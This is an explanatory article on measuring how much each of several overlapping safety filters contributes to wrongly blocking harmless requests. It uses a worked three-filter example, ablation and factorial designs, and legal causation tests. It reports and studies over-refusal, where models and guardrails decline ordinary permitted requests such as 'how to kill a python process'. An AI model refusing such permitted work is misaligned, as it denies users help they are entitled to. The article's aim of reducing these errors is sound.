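# Attributing Over-Blocking to Safety Filters That Fire on the Same Inputs

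## How several filters come to block the same harmless request

Attributing over-blocking means working out how much of the damage from wrong blocks each safety filter caused. Over-blocking happens when a filter blocks, refuses or downgrades an input that the policy meant to allow. For example, a nurse asks a chatbot about a lab result and gets an error message, or a platform takes down a harmless joke. Attribution is trivial with one filter, but online platforms and AI services usually run several, and a harmless request often sets off more than one. Switching off any one of those filters leaves the request blocked, so no single filter looks responsible, even though together they caused the block.

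An operator who wants fewer wrong blocks has to decide which classifier to retrain or which keyword list to prune, and that requires a number for how much each filter contributes to the wrong blocks. Several defensible ways of calculating this number give different results.

### What counts as a filter

A filter is any rule, keyword list or classifier that can make a system block a request, post or answer. It fires when an input meets that filter's own test for blocking.

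The simplest filter is a keyword list, which fires whenever a listed word appears, whatever the context. Classifiers are statistical models that developers train on labelled examples. In the common design, the classifier computes a risk score for a text, and the system blocks the text if the score exceeds a fixed threshold. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kuamr, Birur and colleagues, 2025) sets out this design formally. Another design, which takes more compute, gives the text to a second language model with written instructions to accept or reject it. Operators mix these filters freely. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, a customer can switch on word filters, content filters, denied topics and sensitive information filters for the same application.

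An input filter checks the user's request, and an output filter checks the model's draft answer. The Azure OpenAI service has both, and Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* lists the categories its classifiers screen for in prompts and completions.

Even without external filters, language models decline some requests because their developers trained them to. This trained refusal acts as another filter, though an operator cannot simply switch it off. OpenAI separates these layers in testing. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it ran its benchmarks for safe answers on the model without system-level safeguards, and it treats its production classifiers as a further layer. When a language model or its filters decline a harmless request, the over-blocking is usually called over-refusal. Kuamr and colleagues write the rate of such errors as the conditional probability P(reject | safe),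 the fraction of safe texts that the guardrail rejects.

The definition of over-blocking includes downgrading, and it depends on what the policy meant to allow. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) illustrates both points. When the biology classifier fires on a request to the model Claude Fable 5, the system sends the request to a less capable model, so the user still gets an answer, but a weaker one. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, including a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely benign. It counts blocks inside that margin as false positives, even though it accepted them on purpose, and in August 2026 it narrowed the classifier enough to cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. Blocks on professional virology or drug development are not over-blocking, even when they affect legitimate researchers, because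 the policy intends them.

### How systems combine their filters

In an any-filter system, each filter checks the same input independently, and the system blocks the input as soon as any filter fires. AWS Bedrock checks each input against all the configured policies in parallel and returns a fixed blocked message if any policy intervenes. NVIDIA's *Parallel Execution of Input and Output Rails* gives a sample configuration of the same type, in which a content-safety check and a topic check run on the user's message in parallel. Adding a filter to such a system can add blocks but cannot remove any.

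Other systems add up points. The OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS), a public set of detection rules for web application firewalls, gives each matching rule between 2 and 5 points by default, depending on severity, and blocks a request when the total reaches a threshold. CRS's *Anomaly Scoring* recommends an inbound threshold of 5. A single "critical" match (5 points) therefore blocks a request, as do a "notice" (2 points) and a "warning" (3 points) together. In the second case, removing either rule would release the request, whereas in a system where any one filter can block, two filters that fire together are each sufficient.

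A points system makes the same decisions as an any-filter system if its threshold is low enough. In *Trust Is Not a Score*, Zabolotnii (2026) proves this for signals that are either on or off and carry positive weights. When each signal fires alone in at least one case, the two systems always agree if and only if the threshold is no higher than the lightest signal's weight. Any one signal is then enough to reach the threshold, while a higher threshold would miss the case in which only the lightest signal fires. Zabolotnii also found this kind of miss in a vendor's introductory example, which quarantines a message when a weighted sum of three probabilities reaches 0.6. A message with an 85% probability of being a request for credentials scores only 0.38 and passes.

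The remaining arrangement is the routed chain, in which a later filter sees only the inputs that an earlier filter passes on. In some chains the earlier filter passes on what looks clean. Bedrock's output checks, for example, see only answers to requests that passed the input checks. In other chains the earlier filter passes on what looks suspicious, and the system acts only if both filters fire. *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of AI tools for penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses in a computer system), gives the example of a scorer with a false-positive rate of 0.3 followed by a judge with a rate of 0.1. If the two err independently, their combined rate is 0.03. The same pair in an any-filter system would wrongly block 37% of harmless inputs.

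Later stages can also overrule earlier ones, and when they do, how often a filter fires is a poor guide to what users experience. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) audits a pipeline that screens traffic between language models and outside tools for hidden malicious instructions. The rule stage alone would have flagged 801 benign records, more than half of the benign traffic. Later stages cleared 750 of them and flagged 127 other benign records, leaving 178 flagged in total.

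Attribution is easiest to study in an any-filter system, which blocks a request if at least one filter fires. The outcome depends only on which filters fire, so there are no weights or routing to account for.

### Why one harmless request trips several filters

Several filters can block the same harmless request partly because one word can trigger all of them, even when their designs differ. For example, programmers often ask "How to kill a python process". *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses this request to illustrate over-refusal by a language model itself. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) uses nearly the same case, "kill" in the sense of ending a computer process, for a separate guardrail that relies too heavily on surface wording. A keyword list containing "kill" would also flag the request.

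Single words measurably affect trained refusal. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took harmless prompts that language models refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym that had no harmful association. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models, while replacing an inert word changed them by 2 points at most. They also appended some of the most alarming words to 20 harmless prompts that the model Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused, and refusals rose by 37 points compared with neutral words. When they ranked the vocabulary by how strongly each word pushes a model toward refusal, the rankings of the seven other models correlated with that of Qwen3.5-4B at between 0.36 and 0.76, where 1 would mean an identical order. The models therefore share many of their sensitivities, but not all. These results concern models' own refusals. Applying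 them to stand-alone classifiers is an inference, but it suggests that filters will overlap partially more often than completely.

Recent guardrails handle many of these cases correctly. XSTest is a test set that includes harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "How can I not bomb the test at school?" *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* reports that the guardrail Arbiter wrongly flagged 4.8% of the benign prompts in XSTest. A newer guardrail, LR-Guard, wrongly flagged 4.0%, according to *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026). These rates don't show whether two guardrails wrongly flag the same prompts, which has to be measured separately.

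Several filters may block the same harmless request because filters often learn from similar material. The tested versions of Arbiter and LR-Guard, for example, both have the dataset WildGuardMix in their names. If a dataset contains few harmless questions about poisons, every classifier trained on it is likely to over-block such questions. The wording of training examples matters too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) attributes a significant part of false refusals to the stock refusal statements in safety-tuning data, and models trained with the same statements can be expected to have the same problem. The extreme case is a pair of filters that share an underlying model and differ only in their prompts. *Agentic Security* calls such a pair "one detector with extra latency" because the two tend to fail on the same inputs.

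Policies also overlap, even when the filters work as intended. Microsoft's table of categories lists bullying under hate, violence and self-harm, so a harmless account of being bullied at school is near the boundary of all three. How organisations work can add to the overlap. *Compliance-Scored Best-of-N Guardrail Orchestration for Multimodal Document Generation in Payments Dispute Defense* (2026) describes an older production system in which different teams implemented "similar" rules, for instance on what counts as a leak of personal data, in slightly different ways that drifted apart over time. Such filters probably agree on most inputs and disagree on borderline ones.

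### A running example

An AI service might run three input filters in an any-filter system: a biology classifier (A), a cybersecurity classifier (B) and a keyword list (C). This setup is fairly realistic, since Anthropic, for example, runs automated classifiers on every request to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The filters can easily overlap because biology and computer security share words such as "virus", "vector", "payload" and "injection". A student who asks how a virus delivers its payload could set off all three.

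In this invented example, the service receives 10,000 harmless requests and blocks 160 of them, numbers small enough to check by hand. The 160 wrong blocks can be grouped by firing pattern, which is the exact set of filters that fire on a request.

| Firing pattern | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|
| A only | 40 |
| B only | 20 |
| C only | 0 |
| A and B | 20 |
| A and C | 10 |
| B and C | 40 |
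| A, B and C | 30 |
| Total | 160 |

Exactly one filter fires on 60 requests, exactly two fire on 70, and all three fire on 30. Whenever the keyword list catches a harmless request, at least one classifier catches it too. A points system could therefore set its threshold above the smallest weight and still block the same 160 requests, for example with 5 points for each classifier, 2 for the keyword list and a threshold of 5. Zabolotnii's proof does not rule this out, because it requires every signal to fire alone on at least one input, and the keyword list never does.

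A configuration is a choice of which filters are switched on. Three filters allow eight configurations, from all off to all on. The firing patterns are enough to calculate how many harmless requests each configuration blocks, as long as switching one filter off doesn't change how the others behave.

### The two figures that ordinary logs give

Ordinary logs seldom contain a table like the one above, partly because many systems stop checking a request once one filter blocks it. Operators can usually get one of two simpler figures instead.

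One measure is a filter's own count, the number of harmless inputs on which it fires, whether or not other filters fire too. A's own count is 40 + 20 + 10 + 30 = 100, B's is 110, and C's is 80. Platforms count posts that do break the rules in the same way. In TikTok's enforcement report for the first quarter of 2023, for example, a video that violates several policies counts once under each.

The other is first-to-fire credit, which assigns each blocked request to the first filter that fires on it. If the service runs the filters in the order A, B, C, then A is credited with all 100 requests it fires on, B with the 60 that A missed, and C with none. In the order C, B, A, the keyword list (C) is credited with 80, B with 40 of the rest, and A with the last 40.

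| Filter | Own count | First-to-fire credit, order A, B, C | First-to-fire credit, order C, B, A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (biology) | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| B (cybersecurity) | 110 | 60 | 40 |
| C (keywords) | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Sum | 290 | 160 | 160 |

First-to-fire credit often arises without anyone choosing it. In NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*, the error message that the toolkit returns when it blocks part of a streamed answer has room for one filter's name. In Traefik's *Parallel LLM Guard*, all the filters start together, but the software cancels the rest as soon as one blocks, so the order depends on speed. A keyword list takes less time than a neural classifier, so in practice C would probably get credit for most of its 80.

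Large platforms also attribute each item to a single violation, but they choose it by severity instead of time. According to Meta's *Content actioned*, the company attributes a removal to one primary violation, typically the most severe. YouTube has the same rule, and when there are several severe violations, its reviewers pick the one that is most obvious or most indicative of the uploader's intent. Both rules cover real violations, but a severity ranking applied to wrong blocks would act just like a fixed order of filters. If the operator ranked biology above cybersecurity and both above keywords, the figures would be 100, 60 and 0.

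Both figures are useful. A filter's own count depends only on its own verdicts, so the team that maintains the filter can compute it without help from other teams. Dividing own counts by the 10,000 harmless requests gives the filters' false-positive rates (1.0%, 1.1% and 0.8%), which don't change when someone changes another filter. Removing a filter from a system that blocks when any filter fires can never release more requests than that filter's own count. First-to-fire credit takes even less computation, because the system can stop at the first block. The credits add up to the true total of 160, and each complaint can be directed to a single filter. Either figure is often enough to find a noisy filter. If a new keyword list began to fire on 3,000 of the 10,000 requests, its own count would show it at once, and so would first-to-fire credit unless earlier filters had already caught most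 of the same requests.

Each filter's own count, the number of harmless requests that set it off, is not enough for attribution. The own counts for A, B and C are 100, 110 and 80. They add up to 290, but users suffered only 160 wrong blocks, because the sum counts a request once for every filter it sets off. The true total cannot be recovered from the own counts alone. The same three counts are compatible with 290 blocked requests if the filters never overlap, and with only 110 if every request that sets off A or C also sets off B. An operator who knows only the own counts therefore cannot tell whether the system has three separate problems or one problem that shows up in all three filters.

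First-to-fire credit gets the total right, but how it divides that total depends on the order in which the filters happen to fire. The keyword list's credit goes from 0 to 80 when the order changes, even though the filters and the blocked requests stay the same. Over all six possible orders, A's credit ranges from 40 to 100, B's from 20 to 110 and C's from 0 to 80. In a system that cancels the slower filters, moving a classifier to faster hardware could shift the blame onto it. Assigning credit by severity is more stable, but a severity ranking reflects which rule the company cares about most and doesn't help identify which filter to repair to let more harmless requests through.

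The team behind GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, considered checking the chatbot's answers against each rule separately. It instead decided to put all the rules into a single call to a language model, which was faster and cheaper. *Output guardrails* (2024) records this decision and lists reduced transparency among the drawbacks. For attribution, a combined check like this counts as one filter unless it returns a separate verdict on each rule.

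### Four methods and their questions

Four methods take account of what happens when several filters fire together, and each answers a different question.

- Removing one filter at a time: how many harmless requests would get through if the operator switched off this filter and left the others running?
- Testing every combination, which statisticians call a full factorial design: how much does this filter add to the number of wrong blocks on average, over all the configurations of the other filters?
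- Dividing the cost with the Shapley value, a rule from the theory of cooperative games: what share of the 160 should each filter carry, if the shares must add up to 160 and no order of switching the filters on may count for more than another?
- Reporting the overlap separately with interaction indices: how much of the cost belongs to a group of filters together, and not to any of its members singly?

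## Removing one filter at a time

The most direct way to measure a filter's contribution is to switch it off, leave the others running, and count the harmless requests that now get through. Machine-learning researchers call this a leave-one-out ablation. The result is useful because it forecasts the effect of a change the operator can make today. If the figure for a filter is 40, dropping that filter frees 40 requests. The method compares the current system only with versions that have one filter removed, so nobody has to guess how configurations that no one would deploy might behave. It also needs just one run per filter, plus one with everything on. Ten filters take 11 runs, whereas testing every combination takes 1,024.

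Let N be the full set of filters and v the number of harmless inputs that the system blocks with a given set of filters running. The unique cost of filter i is then

unique cost of i = v(N) − v(N without i)

For the three filters in the running example, the calculation goes as follows.

| Filters running | Harmless requests blocked | Unique cost of the missing filter |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 160 | – |
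| B and C | 120 | A (biology): 40 |
| A and C | 140 | B (cybersecurity): 20 |
| A and B | 160 | C (keywords): 0 |

In an any-filter system, the operator can skip the extra runs if the logs record whether each filter fired on each request. The over-blocking unique to a filter is the number of harmless requests on which it alone fires.

A filter's unique cost is also the most over-blocking that repairing that filter alone can remove. If the biology team retrains A until it never fires on a harmless request, only 40 more requests get through, because B or C still blocks the other 60 that A used to fire on. The keyword list's unique cost is zero, so pruning it lets no more harmless requests through while the two classifiers stay as they are. Whether to keep the list depends on the harmful requests that only the list catches, and the operator has to repeat the subtraction on harmful traffic to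 find them.

Lawyers use the same idea to decide whether one thing caused another. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), an employment discrimination case, the U.S. Supreme Court majority explained that a court applies the "but-for" test by varying a single factor and checking whether the result would have been different. A factor that makes such a difference is a but-for cause. A filter's unique cost is the number of blocked requests for which that filter is a but-for cause of the block.

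### A hundred wrong blocks without an owner

The system wrongly blocks 160 requests. For 60 of them, only one of the filters A, B and C fires. Two or three filters fire on each of the other 100, so removing any single filter doesn't unblock them.

The undercount is larger for some filters than for others. B fires on the most harmless requests, 110, but at least one other filter also fires on 90 of them, so removing B would unblock only 20, half as many as removing A. C fires on 80 harmless requests, but removing it would unblock none, because other filters fire on all of them. An operator who ranked the filters by these results would wrongly conclude that C, the keyword list, makes no mistakes.

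Researchers find the same shortfall when they remove components from other systems. *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026) removed four components of an image-analysis model one at a time. The four losses in accuracy added up to 0.0284, while the full model beat the bare network it was built on by 0.0925. The paper attributes the gap to overlap in what the components do, which lets the rest compensate when one is removed. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The study ran each configuration only once and never trained a version with all four components off, so part of the gap may have other causes.

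### Two rules charged for one block

Removing one filter at a time can also overcount wrong blocks. For example, in a points system with a threshold of 5, a harmless request that matches only a 3-point rule and a 2-point rule is blocked, but removing either rule would release it. The method therefore attributes the same wrong block to both rules. If 50 harmless requests matched only these two rules, the attributed total would be 100 wrong blocks, although the system had made 50.

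The undercount and the overcount have the same cause. A filter is decisive for a blocked request if removing that filter alone would release the request. Adding up the number of requests released by removing each filter on its own counts each request once for every decisive filter, so the total omits requests with no decisive filter and overcounts those with more than one.

- In an any-filter system a blocked request has one decisive filter or none, so removal can undercount but never overcount.
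- In a points system the number of decisive rules can be anything from zero to the number of rules that match. Four rules worth 2 points each give a total of 8, and removing one still leaves 6, so none of the four is decisive.

The errors can cancel in the total. Suppose a system blocks one request because of four 2-point rules and another because of the 3-and-2 pair. Removing one rule at a time attributes two blocks in total, which is correct, but it attributes one to each rule in the pair and none to the other four.

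### Two fires and the NESS test

Courts have faced the same problem. In *Kingston v. Chicago & N. W. Ry. Co.*, decided by the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 1927, sparks from a locomotive had started one fire, and a second fire had an unknown origin. The two merged and destroyed the plaintiff's property, though either would have destroyed it alone. Under a strict but-for test, neither fire caused the loss, because the property would have burned without it. The court nevertheless held the railway liable for the entire loss. It reasoned that allowing each of two wrongdoers to plead the other's wrong as a defence "would permit both wrongdoers to escape."

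Philosophers and legal theorists call such an outcome overdetermined, meaning that more causes were at work than the outcome needed. In *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (2001), the legal scholar Richard Wright, who has spent decades on a test that can handle these cases, calls it absurd to conclude that neither fire contributed. He argues that the but-for test is reliable when it identifies a cause but can't rule one out. Removing filter A alone reduces over-blocking by 40, which proves that A contributes, but the zero reduction from removing C alone leaves open whether C does.

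Wright's alternative is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", which he developed from a 1959 proposal by the legal philosophers Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré. A condition contributed to an outcome if and only if some set of conditions that actually existed was sufficient for the outcome with that condition and insufficient without it. Suppose B and C both fire on a harmless request. B's firing and the system's rule that any firing blocks the request are together sufficient for the block. The rule alone is not sufficient, so B contributed. The same reasoning, applied to C's firing and the rule, shows that C contributed too.

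The test also covers causes that are too weak to act alone. Wright discusses a 1904 New York case, *Warren v. Parkhurst*, in which 26 mill owners discharged sewage into a creek and the stench ruined a neighbour's property. Each owner's share was trivial, and the harm would probably have been the same if any one of them had stopped. The court answered, "No one defendant caused that injury. All of the defendants did cause it." Likewise, none of the four 2-point rules can block the request alone and none is needed, but any three reach the threshold, and each is necessary to any set of three that includes it.

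In an any-filter system where every filter finishes its check, every filter that fires on a blocked request passes the NESS test. Each filter therefore counts as contributing to every wrong block on which it fired. This corrects the mistaken finding that the keyword list was not responsible, but the filters' counts again add up to 290 for 160 blocked requests. The test identifies which filters contributed, but not how to divide responsibility for the wrong blocks among them.

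If one fire had burned the house down before the other arrived, only the earlier fire would be a cause, which Wright calls preemption. Slower filters are like the late fire when software cancels the remaining filters at the first block, as Traefik's does. By the NESS test, only the filter that blocks first is a cause. Unique cost is zero for every filter in both situations, as long as at least one of the slower filters would also have blocked the request.

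Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl formalise both patterns in *Causes and Explanations* (2013), using the example of two arsonists who drop lit matches in a dry forest. In one version, either match is enough to burn the forest down, as in an any-filter system, and in the other it takes both, as with the 3-and-2 pair. Their definition counts each match as a cause in both versions because it lets the investigator change other facts before testing for a difference. In the first version, if one match is left unlit, whether the forest burns depends on the other.

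*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2018) quantifies this by defining a factor's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that must change before the outcome depends on that factor. When a candidate wins a vote 11–0, five voters must switch sides before each remaining vote is critical, so each voter's degree is 1/6. When A, B and C all fire on a harmless request, two filters must stop firing before the third is decisive, so each filter's degree is 1/3. This corrects the undercount but not the overcount, because each rule in the 3-and-2 pair is already decisive and has a degree of 1. The degrees also don't generally add up to one. For example, the eleven voters' degrees add up to 11/6.

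### Removing a filter is not the reverse of adding it

Two other experiments often pass for the same thing as removal. One runs each filter alone, which amounts to adding it to a system with no filters. The other switches the filters on one after another and records how much each adds to those before it. On the running example and the 3-and-2 pair, the three experiments give these results:

| Experiment | A | B | C | Sum (160 blocked) | 3-point rule | 2-point rule | Sum (1 blocked) |
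|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each filter alone | 100 | 110 | 80 | 290 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Added in the order listed | 100 | 60 | 0 | 160 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Removed from the full system | 40 | 20 | 0 | 60 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Running a filter alone shows how much over-blocking it would cause as the only filter. In a system that blocks an input when any filter fires, this equals the filter's own count. The result is too high where filters duplicate each other and too low where they have to act together to block an input. Removing one filter at a time produces the opposite errors.

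Cumulative addition shows how over-blocking grew in a system built filter by filter. Its figures always add up to the total. In an any-filter system, they equal the first-to-fire credits and depend on filter order in the same way. The first filter is credited with all the over-blocking it would cause alone, and the last with only the over-blocking that no other filter would cause. A vendor who wants to show that a new filter causes little over-blocking can therefore add it last. If it overlaps heavily with the older filters, its figure will be small however often it fires.

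Published evaluations mix these experiments. In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) classified 19 layered defences against prompt injection (hostile instructions planted in text that a language model reads). They found twelve of the defences through keyword searches in November 2026 and seven through a further search with fixed criteria. Evaluations of 16 of the defences measure how much components contribute by removing or isolating them, and evaluations of the other three don't measure this.

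Those 16 defences are evaluated in different ways. Going by the method listed for each, nine evaluations run parts alone, only four remove parts in the strict sense, four build the system up in steps, and one tests every subset of its layers. (Two defences use two methods each.) So "each component contributes" can mean different things in different papers, and the figures aren't comparable.

The survey is limited as evidence about over-blocking because its sample is small, it covers one narrow area of security, and these ablations usually aim to show which attacks each stage catches, not which harmless inputs it blocks. But removing a stage works the same way for both purposes, so a team that already does this to measure detection can count wrong blocks in the same runs. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş's own experiments, on a gateway called BARBICAN, concern the further difficulty that "off"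 can mean several things when one stage feeds another.

Some systems that researchers ablate contain pairs of filters that removal handles badly. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) describes a safety system for small language models whose input check rejects a request if either a pattern rule or a trained detector fires, unless the request first matches a list of known harmless patterns. If a harmless request isn't matched by the list and sets off both the rule and the detector, removal would attribute the wrong block to neither. The list would have a negative unique cost, because removing it can only add wrong blocks.

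### What happens when one component duplicates another

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration of the undercount. It studies how much credit each agent in a team of language-model agents deserves for a joint answer. In its extreme case, three agents all give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing any one of them leaves the score at 14, so each agent's contribution by removal is 14 − 14 = 0, and the three contributions add up to 0 instead of 14.

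They also tested removal on 50 medical questions, with three agents working on separate parts of each problem. They compared the results with exact Shapley values, computed by scoring every combination of agents. Removal did poorly even without deliberate duplication, with a rank correlation of 0.575, where 1 would mean the same order. In one case, agent A's Shapley value was 3 points and agent B's was 11, but their removal scores were 0 and 8. When they then gave every agent an identical clone, the correlation fell to zero, because removing one agent left its clone to do the same work.

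"Error" in this experiment means disagreement with the Shapley value, so the result can't show that the Shapley value is the better measure. Whichever measure one prefers, the result shows that removal can't distinguish a strong contributor from a weak one when both have a perfect substitute. Removal also took fewer runs, four per case compared with seven for the Shapley value.

Removal did better where the roles hardly overlapped. Jiang and colleagues compared it with their own variant of the Shapley value in four other workflows, which they designed with clear divisions of labour and little scope for later agents to reconstruct missing work. The rank correlations ranged from 0.667 to 0.975, with a mean of 0.81. The method's reliability depends on how much the components overlap, and an operator can't tell that from the unique costs alone. A filter may have a low unique cost because it rarely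 misfires, or because it misfires constantly but almost always on inputs that other filters also block.

### The case for zero

A defender of removal can accept all of this and still argue that zero is the right share for C, the keyword list. An operator deciding whether to drop the list wants to know how many more harmless requests that would let through, and the answer is none. A positive share would be misleading as a forecast, because the operator would expect complaints to fall after deleting the list, and they wouldn't.

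This view has a legal precedent. In *Cook v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie R. Co.* (1898), the Wisconsin Supreme Court excused a railway whose fire had merged with another for which no one was known to be responsible. The court observed that without the railway's fire, "the loss would have been the same in all respects". In *Kingston*, the court later declined to apply *Cook* to the facts before it, but it accepted that a wrongdoer may still escape liability when the other fire had a natural cause, such as lightning.

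Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, argue that cases like these combine two separate questions: whether the defendant's conduct contributed to the harm, and whether the victim would have suffered the same harm anyway. The second can be a reason to limit liability even for someone who did contribute. On their analysis, zero correctly describes how much removing one filter would change, but it is wrong to infer that the filter did not contribute.

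The same distinction applies to filters, and the exemption for lightning applies by analogy to a model's trained refusal, which the operator can't switch off. If the model would decline a request anyway, removing the operator's keyword list wouldn't release it, and that is all the operator needs to know. The case is different when both filters belong to the same operator. In the running example, 40 harmless requests set off only B and C. The cybersecurity team can truthfully report that removing its classifier would not release them, and the team that maintains the keyword list can say the same about its list. If each team considers only the requests that removing its own filter would release, those 40 stay blocked indefinitely, although switching off both filters would release them.

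Even for a single decision, the zero holds only while the set of filters stays the same. Once the operator deletes the keyword list, the over-blocking caused only by the biology classifier rises from 40 to 50, and that caused only by the cybersecurity classifier rises from 20 to 60, although neither classifier has changed. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) found the same dependence in a prompt that tells a language model how to screen out a scanner's false alarms. One of the prompt's five elements was a backup for another. Removing elements one at a time would not have revealed this, and the paper recommends that ablation studies of prompts routinely remove elements jointly as well.

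## Testing every combination of filters

A full factorial design extends joint removal by testing every combination of filters, from none to all. The running example has eight combinations. With all filters off, the service blocks no harmless requests. It blocks 100 with only A on, 110 with only B and 80 with only C. It blocks 160 with A and B, 140 with A and C, 120 with B and C, and 160 with all three. From these totals, an operator can calculate how many wrong blocks each filter adds to each combination of the others.

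| Filter | Added to no filters | Added to one other filter | Added to both others | Average (main effect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (biology) | 100 | 50 (with B), 60 (with C) | 40 | 62.5 |
| B (cybersecurity) | 110 | 60 (with A), 40 (with C) | 20 | 57.5 |
| C (keywords) | 80 | 40 (with A), 10 (with B) | 0 | 32.5 |

Removing one filter at a time gives only the "both others" column, and running each filter alone gives only the first.

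### The case against changing one thing at a time

The design comes from agricultural research. In the 1920s Ronald Fisher was a statistician at Rothamsted, an English research station where experimenters compared fertilisers on plots of land. The accepted rule was to ask Nature one question at a time, which meant varying one factor per experiment. In *The arrangement of field experiments*, Fisher (1926) rejected the rule as "wholly mistaken" and recommended "a logical and carefully thought out questionnaire".

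Yates (1935), in *Complex Experiments*, explained why with an imaginary quarrel between two teams, one looking for the best variety of a new crop and the other for the best fertiliser. The fertiliser team has to pick some variety to test on, and if the first team later finds a better one, nobody knows whether the fertiliser results still hold. The variety team has the same problem with its choice of fertiliser. If the teams grow every variety with every fertiliser, they can see directly whether the results for one depend on the other. Each plot is also "used twice over", once in each comparison.

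An experiment on peas shows what testing one factor at a time can miss. Nitrogen raised the total yield of six plots by 47.8 pounds on land without potash, but by only 19.6 pounds on land with it. Yates pointed out that someone who tested nitrogen only on land with potash would have dismissed its effect as trivial. He also noted that the difference between the two responses could have been due to chance. Testing a filter only while all the others are running could similarly lead someone to dismiss its effect as trivial.

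His example of weighing seven light objects on a scale that needs a zero correction shows the gain in precision most clearly. The obvious plan is to weigh each object once and the empty scale once. The better plan also takes eight weighings but puts the objects on in groups, so that each object is on the scale for four weighings and off it for four. Each of the other objects is on the scale for two weighings in each set of four. The difference between the averages of the two sets gives the object's weight with half the standard error of the obvious plan.

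For three filters, each main effect likewise compares four runs with four others, whereas removal compares one run with one other. If every run has the same amount of independent random error, the operator would need 16 runs of the removal design to match the precision of eight factorial runs. This gain in precision matters for filters that are themselves language models and may change their verdicts from run to run. It matters much less for deterministic classifiers tested on a fixed set of requests, because repeated runs give the same result. For those classifiers, the better reason to use a factorial design is that it shows how the filters overlap.

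Changing one thing at a time is still sensible when runs are few, random error is small and the effects are roughly additive. Filters tend to break the third condition, because the over-blocking they cause isn't additive when they fire on the same requests.

### Main effects and interactions

A filter's main effect is its average added cost over all configurations of the other filters. With v again standing for the number of harmless inputs blocked,

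main effect of i = average of [v(S with i) − v(S)] over every configuration S of the other filters

For A this is (100 + 50 + 60 + 40) / 4 = 62.5, which equals the average over-blocking across the four configurations with A on minus the average across the four with A off.

The interaction between two filters measures how much one filter's effect depends on the other:

interaction of i and j = ½ × (average effect of i with j on − average effect of i with j off)

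The factor of ½ follows Yates; some authors leave it out, which doubles the figure. With the halving, adding the interaction to a filter's main effect gives its effect when the other filter is on, and subtracting it gives its effect when the other filter is off. For example, the interaction of B and C is −27.5, and the keyword list's main effect is 32.5. The keyword list therefore adds an average of 32.5 − 27.5 = 5 wrong blocks when the cybersecurity classifier is on and 32.5 + 27.5 = 60 when it is off. The interaction is −17.5 for A and B and −12.5 for A and C. All three interactions are negative because each pair fires on some of the same harmless requests.

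The three-way interaction is half the change in one pair's interaction when the third filter is turned on. The interaction of A and B is −25 without C and −10 with it, so the three-way interaction is 7.5. Adding A's main effect and every interaction that involves A gives A's unique cost: 62.5 − 17.5 − 12.5 + 7.5 = 40. A factorial test therefore provides all the information that removal would.

The three main effects add up to 152.5, which is 7.5 short of the 160 wrong blocks. Yates derived the general rule that the response to three factors together equals the sum of their main effects plus the three-way interaction.

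In an any-filter system, the shortfall arises because when k filters fire on a request, each makes a difference only in configurations where the other k − 1 are off, which is a fraction 1/2^(k−1) of all configurations. A request that sets off one filter therefore adds 1 to that filter's main effect, and a request that sets off two adds ½ to each, for a total of 1. A request that sets off three adds only ¼ to each, for a total of ¾, so the 30 such requests produce a shortfall of 7.5. The shortfall per request grows quickly as more filters overlap. If ten filters fired on the same request, their main effects would add up to only about 0.02 for that block.

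Another weakness of main effects is that they weight all configurations equally, including ones that nobody would deploy. With ten filters, the main effect of one filter is an average over 512 settings of the other nine, and users face only one of those settings. An operator deciding today whether to drop the keyword list should look at the zero for the full system, not at the 32.5. The average is more useful to an operator who expects the set of filters to change but doesn't know how. Yates warned that the additive law behind main effects "has been provisionally imposed by the statistician", and he advised experimenters who find an interaction to consider each factor's effect with and without the other. For B and C, that means reporting 5 and 60 alongside the 32.5.

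### All the configurations from one pass

If a system blocks an input when any filter fires, its operator usually doesn't need a separate run for each combination of filters. As with removal, one pass with every filter running shows which filters fire on each input, and that is enough to calculate how many inputs each combination would block.

The operator sends the harmless requests through all the filters, lets every filter finish, and records the firing pattern of each request. A configuration would have blocked a request if at least one of its filters is in that request's pattern. To get v(A and C), for example, the operator counts the requests whose pattern includes A or C and finds 140. Repeating the count for each configuration reproduces the whole factorial experiment. Ten filters require 1,024 counts over one table, which takes a computer almost no time. The operator can find main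 effects without these counts by adding up the fractions 1/2^(k−1).

To get complete patterns, the operator has to stop the software from cancelling the slower filters when one filter blocks a request, at least on a sample. People also have to judge which requests were harmless, but only once for all configurations.

Replay also works for a points system if the log records the points from each matching rule. If the log keeps each classifier's risk score, the operator can also use replay to test different thresholds. Three filters with three threshold settings each produce 27 configurations, so replay saves a lot of work.

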